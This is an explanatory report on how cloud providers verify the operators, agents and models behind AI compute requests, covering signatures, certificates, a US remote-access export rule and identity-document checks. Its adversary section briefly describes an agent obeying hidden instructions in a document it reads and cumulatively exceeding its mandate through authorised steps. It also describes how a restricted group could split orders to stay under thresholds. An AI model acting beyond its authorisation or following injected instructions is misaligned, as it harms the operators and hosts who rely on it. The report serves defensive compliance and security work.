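# How cloud providers verify the identity, provenance and operator of AI models and agents

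## What a host has to verify

Cloud providers rent out computing power and answer requests from software, mostly for customers they never meet. To verify identity, they have to establish who is responsible for an account or request, which program is acting, and which AI model controls it. An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as calling a service or renting a machine. The host is the company whose machines run a model or agent, or whose service it calls. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The user is whoever the agent acts for, which may be someone other than the operator.

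Suppose an agent asks a cloud provider for 256 AI chips for 14 days. It says that its name is procurement-7, that it runs on a particular openly published model, and that its operator is Larch Analytics, a Singapore company invented for this example. It also says that Larch is not subject to export restrictions and that the chips are for one of Larch's clients, a university laboratory.

Agents can already make smaller purchases of this kind. Since 30 April, an agent has been able to open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a domain and get an API token (a secret string that gives access to whoever presents it) for deploying code (Cloudflare, 2026). A human must accept the terms of service. The payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity and by default caps the agent's spending at $100 a month per provider. The announcement describes no check on the model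 behind the agent. Few hosts would want one for $100 a month, but they would have more reason to check when an agent orders 256 AI chips.

### Four claims in one request

The request from procurement-7 bundles four claims, and each can hold while the other three fail.

| Claim | What the request asserts | How it can be true while the rest is false |
|---|---|---|
| Operator identity | Larch Analytics runs the agent | Larch did send the request, but it belongs to a restricted group, gave the name of an agent that had no part in it, and uses another model |
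| Operator status | Larch is free of export restrictions | Larch is unrestricted, but a stranger wrote the request and borrowed its name |
| Agent and user | procurement-7 is acting, for the laboratory | Larch has sold the agent, keys and client included, to a restricted company that put a different model behind it |
| Model | The agent runs on the named model | A fraudster downloaded the published model and made up everything else |

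Checking the director's passport therefore does not verify the claim about the model. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly separate the identities of software: the model, the agent as configured with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. They warn that people who conflate these choose the wrong remedy. Their division does not include operator status, which is a property of the company and not of any program.

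The claim about the agent is often the hardest to verify, because many organisations don't give their agents separate identities. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A host that receives a shared key cannot tell which of a company's agents sent it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also distinguishes an identity credential, which establishes who is acting and with what delegated authority, from a claim of reliability, which needs separate evidence.

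### What different hosts can see

How much of the request a host can check for itself depends on the service it sells. A host that sells several services sees different information about the same customer through each one.

A company that rents out raw machines knows much more about its customers than about the software they run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an assessment of what such companies could do for regulators, rates identity checks on large customers as likely feasible. It also holds that a provider can probably recognise a large training run, or the serving of a model at scale, and estimate the computation used. To verify the code or data, the provider would have to inspect them directly, unless hardware attestation (a signed statement from the hardware about what software was loaded) can replace inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that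 each provider's records cover only its own machines, so a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work among several. Providers also cannot rely on power readings alone, which do not distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

A platform that runs agents for its customers starts the programs itself, so it can inspect properties of each process, such as the account it belongs to or the digest of the software package it came from, before issuing it a short-lived credential called a workload identity. The platform can use this credential to identify which of perhaps thousands of identical copies is calling, but not to predict what the agent will do next. Otsuka and colleagues describe this limit as authenticating the container and not the content.

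A service that hosts models loads the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto its own machines, so it knows which file it is running. If a customer supplied the file, the service may know very little about its provenance: who trained it, from which earlier model, and with what changes. The model card that often comes with a model is a voluntary description and doesn't prove that the weights match it. The service also knows more about the account that calls it than about whoever is using that account.

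A network or website that only receives requests is in the worst position to verify an agent, because it has only the message and whatever proof the message carries. Some agents publish an "agent card", a file that lists their name, skills and login method. The operator writes the card, and a valid signature on it shows only which key signed it and that the text hasn't changed since.

### The parts of a check

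Checking a program involves the same parts as checking a passport: a claim, evidence for it, an issuer who vouches for the evidence, a binding between the evidence and whoever presents it, and a time at which the claim was true.

Suppose Larch Analytics says it is the operator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* defines this as a claimed identity, meaning an applicant's declaration that nobody has yet validated or verified. Larch might support its declaration with an extract from the company register. The register is then the issuer, and the extract is only as reliable as the register's procedures. A document that Larch wrote itself would give the host no evidence beyond Larch's own claim.

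An authentic extract does not prove who sent it, because strangers can often obtain one too. NIST therefore requires that identity evidence support both validation, which confirms that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and verification, which binds the evidence to the applicant by confirming that the applicant is its true owner.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent-identity layer in China provides the further link needed to bind an agent to a person. A person proves their identity once to a state identity service, then registers each new agent's public key with a second body. The identity service can match a reference number to the person, and the second body can match the same number to the agent's key, so tracing an agent to a person requires both records. No law requires anyone to bind an agent this way, so the scheme helps only hosts that refuse unbound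 agents.

Evidence can also go out of date. Larch may get a new parent company, and therefore a new status, the day after its register extract is printed. Issuers therefore set expiry dates and publish which credentials they have revoked, and the host has to check both.

A successful check shows that the issuer made the claims in a credential and still stands by them. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web standard for digital credentials, states that verification does not show that the claims are true. The host has to decide whether to believe that issuer on that subject.

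### Digests, signatures and certificates

Software usually checks the issuer's word and the binding by verifying digital signatures. An example with small numbers is enough to show how these signatures work.

Let Larch's request read "256 chips, 14 days". The agent first reduces the text to a digest, a short fingerprint. In this toy version the digest is the sum of the digits: 2 + 5 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 18. Larch has a pair of keys. The public key, which it hands to everybody, consists of the numbers 33 and 3. The private key, which it keeps secret, is 7. To sign, the agent raises the digest to the power of the private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

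18⁷ = 612,220,032, which leaves 6.

The agent sends the request together with the signature, 6. The host raises the signature to the power of 3 and divides by 33 in turn:

6³ = 216, which leaves 18.

It then adds up the digits of the request it received, also gets 18, and concludes that someone with the private key signed this text. If a third party had changed 256 to 956 on the way, the digits would add up to 25 and the check would fail.

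This is a small version of RSA, a common signature method, with two weaknesses that real systems fix. First, a request for 652 chips has the same digit sum as one for 256, so the signature on the original request for 256 would also pass for 652. Real systems compute the digest with a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same result. Second, anyone who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factor in practice. Digests are also useful without signatures. A host that knows the SHA-256 digest of a published model can compute the digest of its own copy and detect a difference of even one bit.

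So far the host knows only that the holder of some private key sent the request. It gets the holder's name from a certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a particular public key belongs to Larch Analytics until a given date. The authority signs this statement with its own private key, and the host checks the signature with the authority's public key, which it already has.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, set out what the receiving side should test when an agent from another organisation presents a certificate:

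- an authority that the host accepts issued it, and the signature is valid;
- it names the key that signed the request;
- the authority is vouching for its own organisation and not for somebody else's;
- the date falls within the period of validity;
- nobody has revoked it.

In their design, an agent's identifier is the SHA-256 digest of its public key, so an impostor cannot simply pick another agent's identifier. They also simulated requests between organisations to measure what happens when the receiving service skips a check. A service that didn't check certificate dates stopped 54% of the attacks that used an expired certificate, and only because the AI model behind it happened to refuse. With the date check, it stopped all of them.

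A signature does not expire on its own, and NIST notes that it does not protect against replay. An eavesdropper who recorded Larch's request and the signature 6 could send both again next week, and the host might set aside another 256 chips. The usual remedy is a nonce, a value that the host never uses twice with the same key. The host sends the nonce and the agent signs it along with the request, so last week's signature would fail verification. Ordinary API tokens lack this protection, because anyone who copies one can use it.

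### Who tries to get past the checks

Five kinds of adversary recur, and they go after different parts of the check.

- A restricted company behind an intermediary. Every document and every key may be genuine, but the company that signs up is not the one that ends up using the chips. In the mid-2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, yet apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. The US rule of November 2026 that restricts this practice covers access through an intermediary and looks to the customer's ultimate parent, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

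- A fraudster with an invented identity, who deceives the issuer at the start. From then on the certificate is real and the signatures are valid, and they lead back to nobody. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, count North Korean identity fraud, enhanced with AI, among the operations already under way.

- A thief of valid credentials. A successful login, in the terms of NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, demonstrates possession and control of an authenticator (a password or key, for instance) bound to someone's identity. A thief has both possession and control. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that state-sponsored groups such as Silk Typhoon go after machine credentials, and that API keys attract them because a key tends to last long and open a great deal. The host may learn who was really using the account only when it traces the damage afterwards.

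- An operator who mislabels its model. In the simulation by Nguyen and Husain, identity checks did nothing against a swapped model, since the agent's key and certificate stay the same. Comparing the running model with the approved one raised the share of swaps stopped from 0% to 100%. But the comparison ran inside the same program as the agent, on honest measurements. An operator who lies about its model usually also controls the machine that would report on it, and that is a much harder case.

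- An agent that acts beyond what its operator authorised. Here all four claims can be true. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent can leave its mandate the moment after it has authenticated, for example because a document it reads contains hidden instructions. It need not even break a rule: Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that steps which are each authorised can add up to an outcome that nobody approved. If Larch allows procurement-7 to rent 64 chips per order, and sets no total, four orders will get it 256.

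## Which customers must be checked, and how far

A large cloud provider has too many customers to investigate who owns each one, and for most of them it has no reason to, so it must first decide which customers to check and how thoroughly. That depends mainly on how much computing power the customer wants, where the machines are, who owns the customer, and how much harm someone could do by misusing the service.

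The order from procurement-7 is large enough to justify a closer look. Larch's Singapore address is a reason to check whether a Chinese company is behind the order, because Chinese companies have rented many chips through Southeast Asia, but the address alone doesn't show that one is. A parent company in China would matter a great deal. The service is less sensitive than, for example, access to a model that is good at breaking into computers. Until recently, hosts could weigh these points largely as they liked. Since November 2026, US export law has decided much of this for data centres outside the United States.

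### The US rule on remote access

The law is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately, while the department is still collecting comments. It adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what technology may leave the United States and who may receive it.

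Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, or to a company elsewhere with a Chinese parent. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that computing services, such as renting out these chips, fell outside the regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

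The new section regulates the service by controlling the hardware. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to re-exporting them or transferring them within a foreign country. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes.

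The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. If a holding company in Luxembourg owned Larch Analytics, and a group in Shenzhen owned the holding company, Larch would be restricted even if all its employees lived in Singapore.

A host must also check whom its direct customers serve. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes power provided to customers who train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. If Larch were entirely Singaporean but rented 1,000 chips to train a model for a client in Shenzhen, the host would still need to know about the client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing agreements to supply computing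 power may not give hosts the information they now need.

The licence requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, and the rule's summary refers to overseas data centres, so a Chinese-owned company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside section 744.24. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever is going to use them, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. A Malaysian company would need one even for chips that serve only local hospitals. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

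### Counting to 12 million

The rule sets its limit at 12 million in aggregate Total Processing Performance (TPP). The TPP of a chip is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, leaving out the doubling that Nvidia advertises for sparse data:

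1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 chips are just under the limit and 758 exceed it. That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The Vanguard's figure of 750, which it took from TechCrunch, is the same result rounded.

| H100 chips available to a restricted company | Aggregate TPP | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 256 at one site, as in procurement-7's order | 4,052,992 | No |
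| 768 at one site, from three such orders | 12,158,976 | Yes |
| 1,000 over two linked sites, 500 at each | 7,916,000 at each; 15,832,000 together | Yes |
| 1,000 over two unrelated hosts, 500 at each | 7,916,000 at each | No, at either host |

According to Katten, two sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A large cloud provider that routinely moves jobs between its data centres would find it hard to argue that they are separate. Even with this test, a restricted company can stay under the limit by running two separate jobs at two unrelated hosts, as the last row of the table shows.

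It is less clear whether a host must add up the computing power it provides to unrelated restricted companies. National Law Review describes access by "a company", which may mean that each customer is counted separately. WilmerHale describes a count of the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at a data centre, which suggests a combined total. If three unrelated Chinese customers rent 300 chips each from a host, each has 4.7 million TPP, which is below the licence threshold, but together they have 14.2 million, which is above it, so a cautious host will add them up.

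TPP is also a rate, like an engine's horsepower, so it doesn't depend on how long the customer uses the chips. Larch's order has the same TPP whether it lasts 14 days or three years.

### What suppliers and hosts must find out

A company needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but it cannot protect itself by not asking. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of that use. The supplier must ask whether the data centre's customers are restricted companies, and the bureau expects the data centre to have checked. National Law Review adds that suppliers should obtain and keep records of those checks.

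Suppose a chip supplier has an order for 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Portugal. It asks who the data centre's main customers are and who ultimately owns them. The data centre replies that a reseller has booked half of the chips and won't disclose its own customers. Under a note to the new section, a data centre's failure to provide enough information is a red flag, whether it refuses or is unable to. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that the supplier is then presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves the red flag before proceeding. The supplier therefore has to get the reseller's customer list, apply for a licence or cancel the shipment. It has the same options whether the reseller is a front company or has ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, because the supplier receives the same answer in both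 cases.

Law firms differ on who has to comply. Katten concentrates on suppliers, while Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) presents the measure as a control on operators of data centres outside the United States. The supplier is responsible when it ships the chips, and the operator is responsible after that. The bureau treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, which needs its own authorisation even if the chips don't move. WilmerHale finds no exception for operators who had no part in importing the hardware, or for data centres that US companies run abroad.

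A host therefore has to keep checking a customer after sign-up. If a Shenzhen group buys Larch in the fifth month of a large contract, the host needs a licence to continue. A supplier that ships without a licence has to warn the recipient that a later change of use could require one.

Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with this much power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then face future export restrictions, even if they have applied. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would exempt the data centre from.

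The rule exempts one use, commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to decide what to show a visitor next. The exemption requires a filing with the bureau and covers only systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese retailer that also used its rented chips to write product descriptions would lose the exemption. A host that rents out raw machines would probably have to rely on the retailer's own account of how it uses them.

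### Conflicting accounts of the rule

Published summaries give at least three dates for the rule, each for a different event. The bureau dated its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), 15 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule was published and took effect on 19 November. The comment period does not postpone any of the duties. National Law Review gives the comment deadline as 19 January 2027, while Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January. The sixtieth day after publication is 18 January, but that is a federal holiday, which probably explains the later date.

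Disagreements about whom the rule covers matter more. Jones Day counts any entity owned or controlled by people or companies in the listed countries as restricted. The bureau describes a narrower licence requirement, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It uses the broader wording for due diligence, which requires data centres, foundries and exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from those countries. A host should therefore record a Chinese investor's 30% stake in a customer, but the stake alone would not make the customer restricted.

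Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which is not among the five countries named in the rule's summary. Morrison Foerster's account suggests that this is because the rule also restores older licence requirements for several country groups, one of which includes the Emirates.

The bureau also maintains that some of this was already illegal. Its October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and National Law Review reports, with surprise, that the bureau now says those words always covered rented computing power. WilmerHale describes a narrower claim, that the older rule applies, for example, where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's total computing power, and that companies that broke it should report themselves. On that account,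 a data centre that rented 60% of its capacity to a Chinese company in 2025 may have broken the older rule, while one that rented out 40% would be subject only to the new limit.

### From a proposal to a rule

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. These checks come from banking, where a business has to establish who its customer is and what risk it poses. Providers would keep records on customers above a threshold and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim argued that controls on rented computing power are more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit the amount and cut off access at any time, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip.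 They also wanted the threshold to change with the technology so that it would cover only the developers of the most advanced models.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that was broader in one respect, because it covered every foreign customer, however small the account. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had issued no final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order on which the reporting requirement was based. The identity checks were based on an earlier order, which he had signed in 2021 and did not revoke. The November 2026 rule amends only the export regulations, so it does not put the 2024 proposal into force.

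In January 2025, the Biden administration instead issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. In the meantime, it imposed many of the same KYC requirements in individual deals, as conditions for access to more computing power, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

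In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews licences for certain chips and required companies receiving the chips to use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that on 31 May the bureau confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to subsidiaries of Chinese and other restricted companies, wherever those subsidiaries operate.

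Congress had meanwhile taken up the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau explicit power over cloud access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, a margin Li called overwhelming in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. According to WilmerHale, it had not become law by mid-November. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

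The stalled bill leaves the rule open to a legal challenge. The bureau had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access, and then regulated remote access without one. WilmerHale therefore doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. The strongest defence is probably that the rule requires licences for hardware, which the bureau clearly may control. That defence is weakest when a host already has its chips and takes on a new customer, because the supposed "transfer" is only a change in who logs in.

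### Duties outside the United States

Other governments have mostly not tied their requirements to the rental of computing power. The European Union's AI Act regulates the developers of general-purpose models and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It does not require cloud providers to identify the developers who rent their machines. British sanctions law forbids companies to make any funds or economic resources available to listed persons, but leaves companies to decide how to identify them.

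China has gone furthest in identifying individuals. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access, domain registration or messaging. The duty depends on the type of service, not its size, so a student with a messaging account must identify herself just as a company must.

Malaysia, where many of the data centres at issue are located, has begun to act on American concerns. According to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026), the country has advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Singapore-based Megaspeed. The Vanguard reports that operators will also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Import records could show that a data centre has 5,000 chips but not who is using them,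 and a blacklist stops working once a listed company reappears under a new name.

### Checks that AI developers impose themselves

For some services, computing power is a poor guide to risk. A customer who wants a model to find weaknesses in a bank's software may need only a few thousand requests, which would take far less than 12 million TPP. Developers that offer their models as a service have therefore set their own conditions, based on who the customer is and what the model can do.

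OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for API access to some of its most capable models. Someone from the organisation submits a government-issued identity document from a supported country. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it slower to open accounts in bulk. Verification ties a real person to the account, but it does not establish who owns the organisation.

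In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its services, such as China. The ban applies wherever the subsidiary operates and, unlike the November 2026 rule, has no minimum size, so it covers even a start-up that spends $20 a month. A thorough search of ownership records would cost more than such an account brings in, so Anthropic probably has to rely on what small customers declare and on signs that emerge later.

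Both companies have added a further layer of checks because of their models' cyber capabilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, gives security professionals who verify their identity fewer restrictions on defensive work. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a chosen group of companies and maintainers of important software. A programme that accepts applications can serve many more defenders, but the developer has to tell them from attackers, who may also have valid identification and a job in computer security. A developer that chooses the members itself mostly avoids this problem, but shuts out small firms that nobody thought to invite.

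### Whether the law should require checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in 2026 that KYC duties intrude on privacy and burden lawful work. Supporters usually reply that a high threshold exempts most customers.

The privacy objection is strongest against measures such as the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to collect identity details from every foreign customer, including hobbyists. The November 2026 rule mainly concerns companies and their parent companies, but it does intrude on commercial secrets. To show that it isn't working for a restricted company, Larch may have to give its client list to a cloud provider that sells competing AI services to the same clients.

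The rule also hinders lawful work because it takes little account of purpose. A Chinese-owned company that wanted 800 H100s for weather forecasting would need its host to have a licence, although the exemption would cover the same chips if the company used them to recommend shoes. The bureau reviews applications case by case and might well approve the forecasting work, but the company would have to wait, and a host with other customers waiting may choose not to apply.

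Very few customers rent 758 H100s, but the limit is low for a measure that the bureau justifies by the danger of advanced models. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit operations, 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to WilmerHale, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, because it counted such an order as low-volume. The limit will also cover more customers as chips improve, unless the bureau raises it. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them reach the limit. Egan and Heim had proposed a moving threshold to avoid this.

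The reply also confuses the customers who need a licence with those who have to answer questions. Two customers with 400 chips each are both under the 758-chip limit, but together they exceed it if they belong to the same Chinese group. A host can't tell whether they do until it has asked both of them, so it has to start asking well below 758 chips.

A host need not ask every customer about ownership, however. Suppose it asks only those renting 100 H100s or more. Seven accounts with 99 chips each would have 693 in total, still under the limit, so a restricted group would need at least eight such accounts, apparently unrelated, to exceed it without being asked about ownership. Eight new customers each renting one chip less than the threshold would be fairly easy to notice. If the threshold were 400 chips, a group could exceed the limit with only two accounts, which the host could miss.

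## Checking identity documents

A host that checks a customer usually starts with a person, even if the customer is a company. Suppose Dana Lim, who manages purchasing at Larch Analytics, opens the account that procurement-7 will use to order its chips. The host needs to find out whether Dana Lim exists, whether she is the one applying, and whether she has authority to sign for Larch.

### From passport to account

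The current US standard for such checks is SP 800-63-4, the 2025 edition of NIST's digital identity guidelines. Its *Identity Proofing Overview* describes three steps that come before the host opens an account: resolution, validation and verification.

During resolution, the host collects one or two documents and enough details, such as a date of birth, address and government-issued number, to tell Lim apart from everyone else it serves, but it does not yet verify her claimed identity.

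To validate a document, software or trained staff check its expiry date, layout and security printing and look for signs of alteration. The host then compares the details with the issuer's records, or with a source that draws on them. The association of US state motor vehicle administrators runs a service that gives access to driving licence records. Some countries offer a national digital identity instead. In Bahrain, customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Rain now identify themselves through a platform that supports one, according to Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction*. If Lim's passport passes validation, the host knows that the passport is real and its details are right, but not that Lim is the person presenting it, because it would also pass if a thief presented it.

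For verification, Lim usually takes a selfie or a short video. Software compares her face with the portrait on the document and runs a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. The host can also post a code to an independently confirmed address. NIST forbids hosts from relying on questions about personal history, such as a previous address, because other people may know the answers.

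The host then enrols Lim by opening the account and binding an authenticator to it, such as a password or a security key. From then on, it normally checks the authenticator instead of her face. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also require a notice to a confirmed address, with instructions for anyone who receives it but didn't apply.

### Signed chips and photographs

Most remote checks use a photograph of the document. Software looks for traces of editing or reprinting and estimates how likely the document is to be genuine. Glare, a poor camera or an unfamiliar type of document can make the estimate less accurate.

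A modern passport also contains a chip that stores the holder's name, date of birth and portrait, and the issuing country digitally signs this data. If the host can read the chip, usually through the applicant's phone, it can verify the signature. The check fails if a forger has changed even one letter of the name.

The signature reveals changes to the data but not copying, because a copy would carry the same signature. Many passports therefore keep a private key inside the chip, and the passport reader sends the chip a fresh challenge to sign, much like the nonce in Larch's request. A valid response shows that a genuine chip took part, but not that the applicant is holding it. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of 53 publications on forged identity documents, warns that someone can relay the exchange to a genuine chip elsewhere. It also notes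 that many remote services cannot read chips.

A stolen passport's chip still produces a valid signature, so reading the chip doesn't replace verification. But it gives the host a portrait that nobody can have swapped, which makes the face comparison more reliable.

### NIST's assurance levels

The check should be more thorough when a false identity would do more harm. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets three levels of assurance and grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence includes a bank or mobile phone account whose provider identified the customer. Strong evidence, such as a driving licence, has a portrait or other biometric and comes from an issuer under regular oversight. Superior evidence also has the issuer's digital signature, and the issuer must have dealt with the person in an attended session.

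| Level | Evidence | Setting | How the applicant shows that it is theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, which may be only fair | Remote or in person | A returned code, a login to a related account, or a face comparison |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Remote or in person | A face comparison, a code posted to a confirmed address, or a digital credential that the applicant unlocks |
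| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | On site, with a trained agent present or watching through a controlled kiosk | A comparison with the portrait or another biometric; the provider also keeps a biometric sample |

A passport alone is enough for IAL2 if the host verifies the chip's signature. If the host can only photograph the passport, it counts as strong evidence at best, and Lim has to produce something else too.

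NIST wrote the standard for government services, so a commercial host can choose whether to follow it. IAL2 seems a reasonable minimum for an order of 256 chips. IAL3 would make impersonation much harder, but a customer in Singapore might have to travel to a site that the host controls. Even at IAL3, the host would not learn what Lim wants the chips for, because NIST's check does not cover a person's suitability for a service.

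### The company and its employee

NIST's steps are for identifying people, but a host can check a company in much the same order. It collects Larch's name, registration number and certificate of incorporation. It then looks up the number in the Singapore company register, because an emailed certificate is easy to edit. The register should show the same name and address, list the directors, and show that the company still exists.

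This shows that Larch was on the register that day. It doesn't show that Larch does any business. It also doesn't show whether the directors run Larch for themselves or as a front for somebody else, which the host has to investigate through ownership records.

The host must also link Lim to the company. If she is a director, it can check her verified name, and any other details the register gives, against her entry in the register. If she is an employee, she will not be listed there, and the host needs a board resolution or a letter from a director with the power to authorise her. It should confirm the letter using contact details found independently, since an impostor would put their own telephone number on the application. An email address at Larch's domain is weaker evidence, because she could have a mailbox there without the authority to sign a large contract.

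Lim's authority can end long before her passport expires. If she resigns in March, a host that checked her in January will still recognise her authenticator in April. Biometric Update reports that ChainIT, which sells digital wallets to companies, claims to solve a similar problem by checking before each payment that the signer still belongs to the organisation and approved that exact transaction. A cloud host can get part of the same protection by having employees log in through Larch's own staff system, so that Lim loses access when Larch closes her account.

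### How the check fails

A false or misused identity can get through in four main ways, and hosts notice them at different times.

| Failure | Step that should catch it | What the host may see |
|---|---|---|
| Forged document | Validation | A chip signature that fails, details that the issuer doesn't recognise, or the same photograph background in several applications |
| Generated face or video | Liveness and injection checks during verification | Video that didn't come from the device's camera, or one face under several names |
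| Genuine document, lent or sold | The face comparison, if the borrower takes it; none, if the holder does | Unrelated accounts that share a device or payment card, or a holder who knows nothing about the order |
| Account taken over after the check | Login and later monitoring | A new device, changed contact details or new keys, followed by unusual orders |

### Forged documents

The *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, distinguishes counterfeiting, which is imitating a whole document, from tampering, which is altering a genuine one. Generative AI has made both cheaper. Das and colleagues cite OnlyFake, an underground service that sold images of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator sold more than 10,000 of them and later pleaded guilty.

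The best recent measurements of how well commercial software detects forged documents come from the US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally, which ran between July 2025 and January 2026. The department tested seven products on genuine American identity documents and on fakes that one of its laboratories had helped to supply. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one met the department's minimum standard on both counts. Microblink says that product was its own and that the standard was an error rate of 10%.

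The table applies the results of three of the systems to 10,000 imaginary applicants, 100 of whom use fake documents.

| System | Genuine documents rejected | Fakes accepted | Honest applicants turned away, of 9,900 | Forgers let in, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best overall (Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% | 312 | 1 |
| The lowest rate of false rejections | 0.6% | 13.8% | 59 | 14 |
| The highest rate of false rejections | Over 97% | Over 10% | Over 9,600 | Over 10 |

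The last system was more likely to accept a fake document than a genuine one. Even with the best system, about three quarters of the people turned away would be honest, because honest applicants far outnumber dishonest ones. A host should therefore check rejected applicants again rather than treat a rejection as proof of fraud.

Accounts of the test differ on which documents it used. Biometric Update mentions Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Both describe American documents, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the software would judge a Singapore passport.

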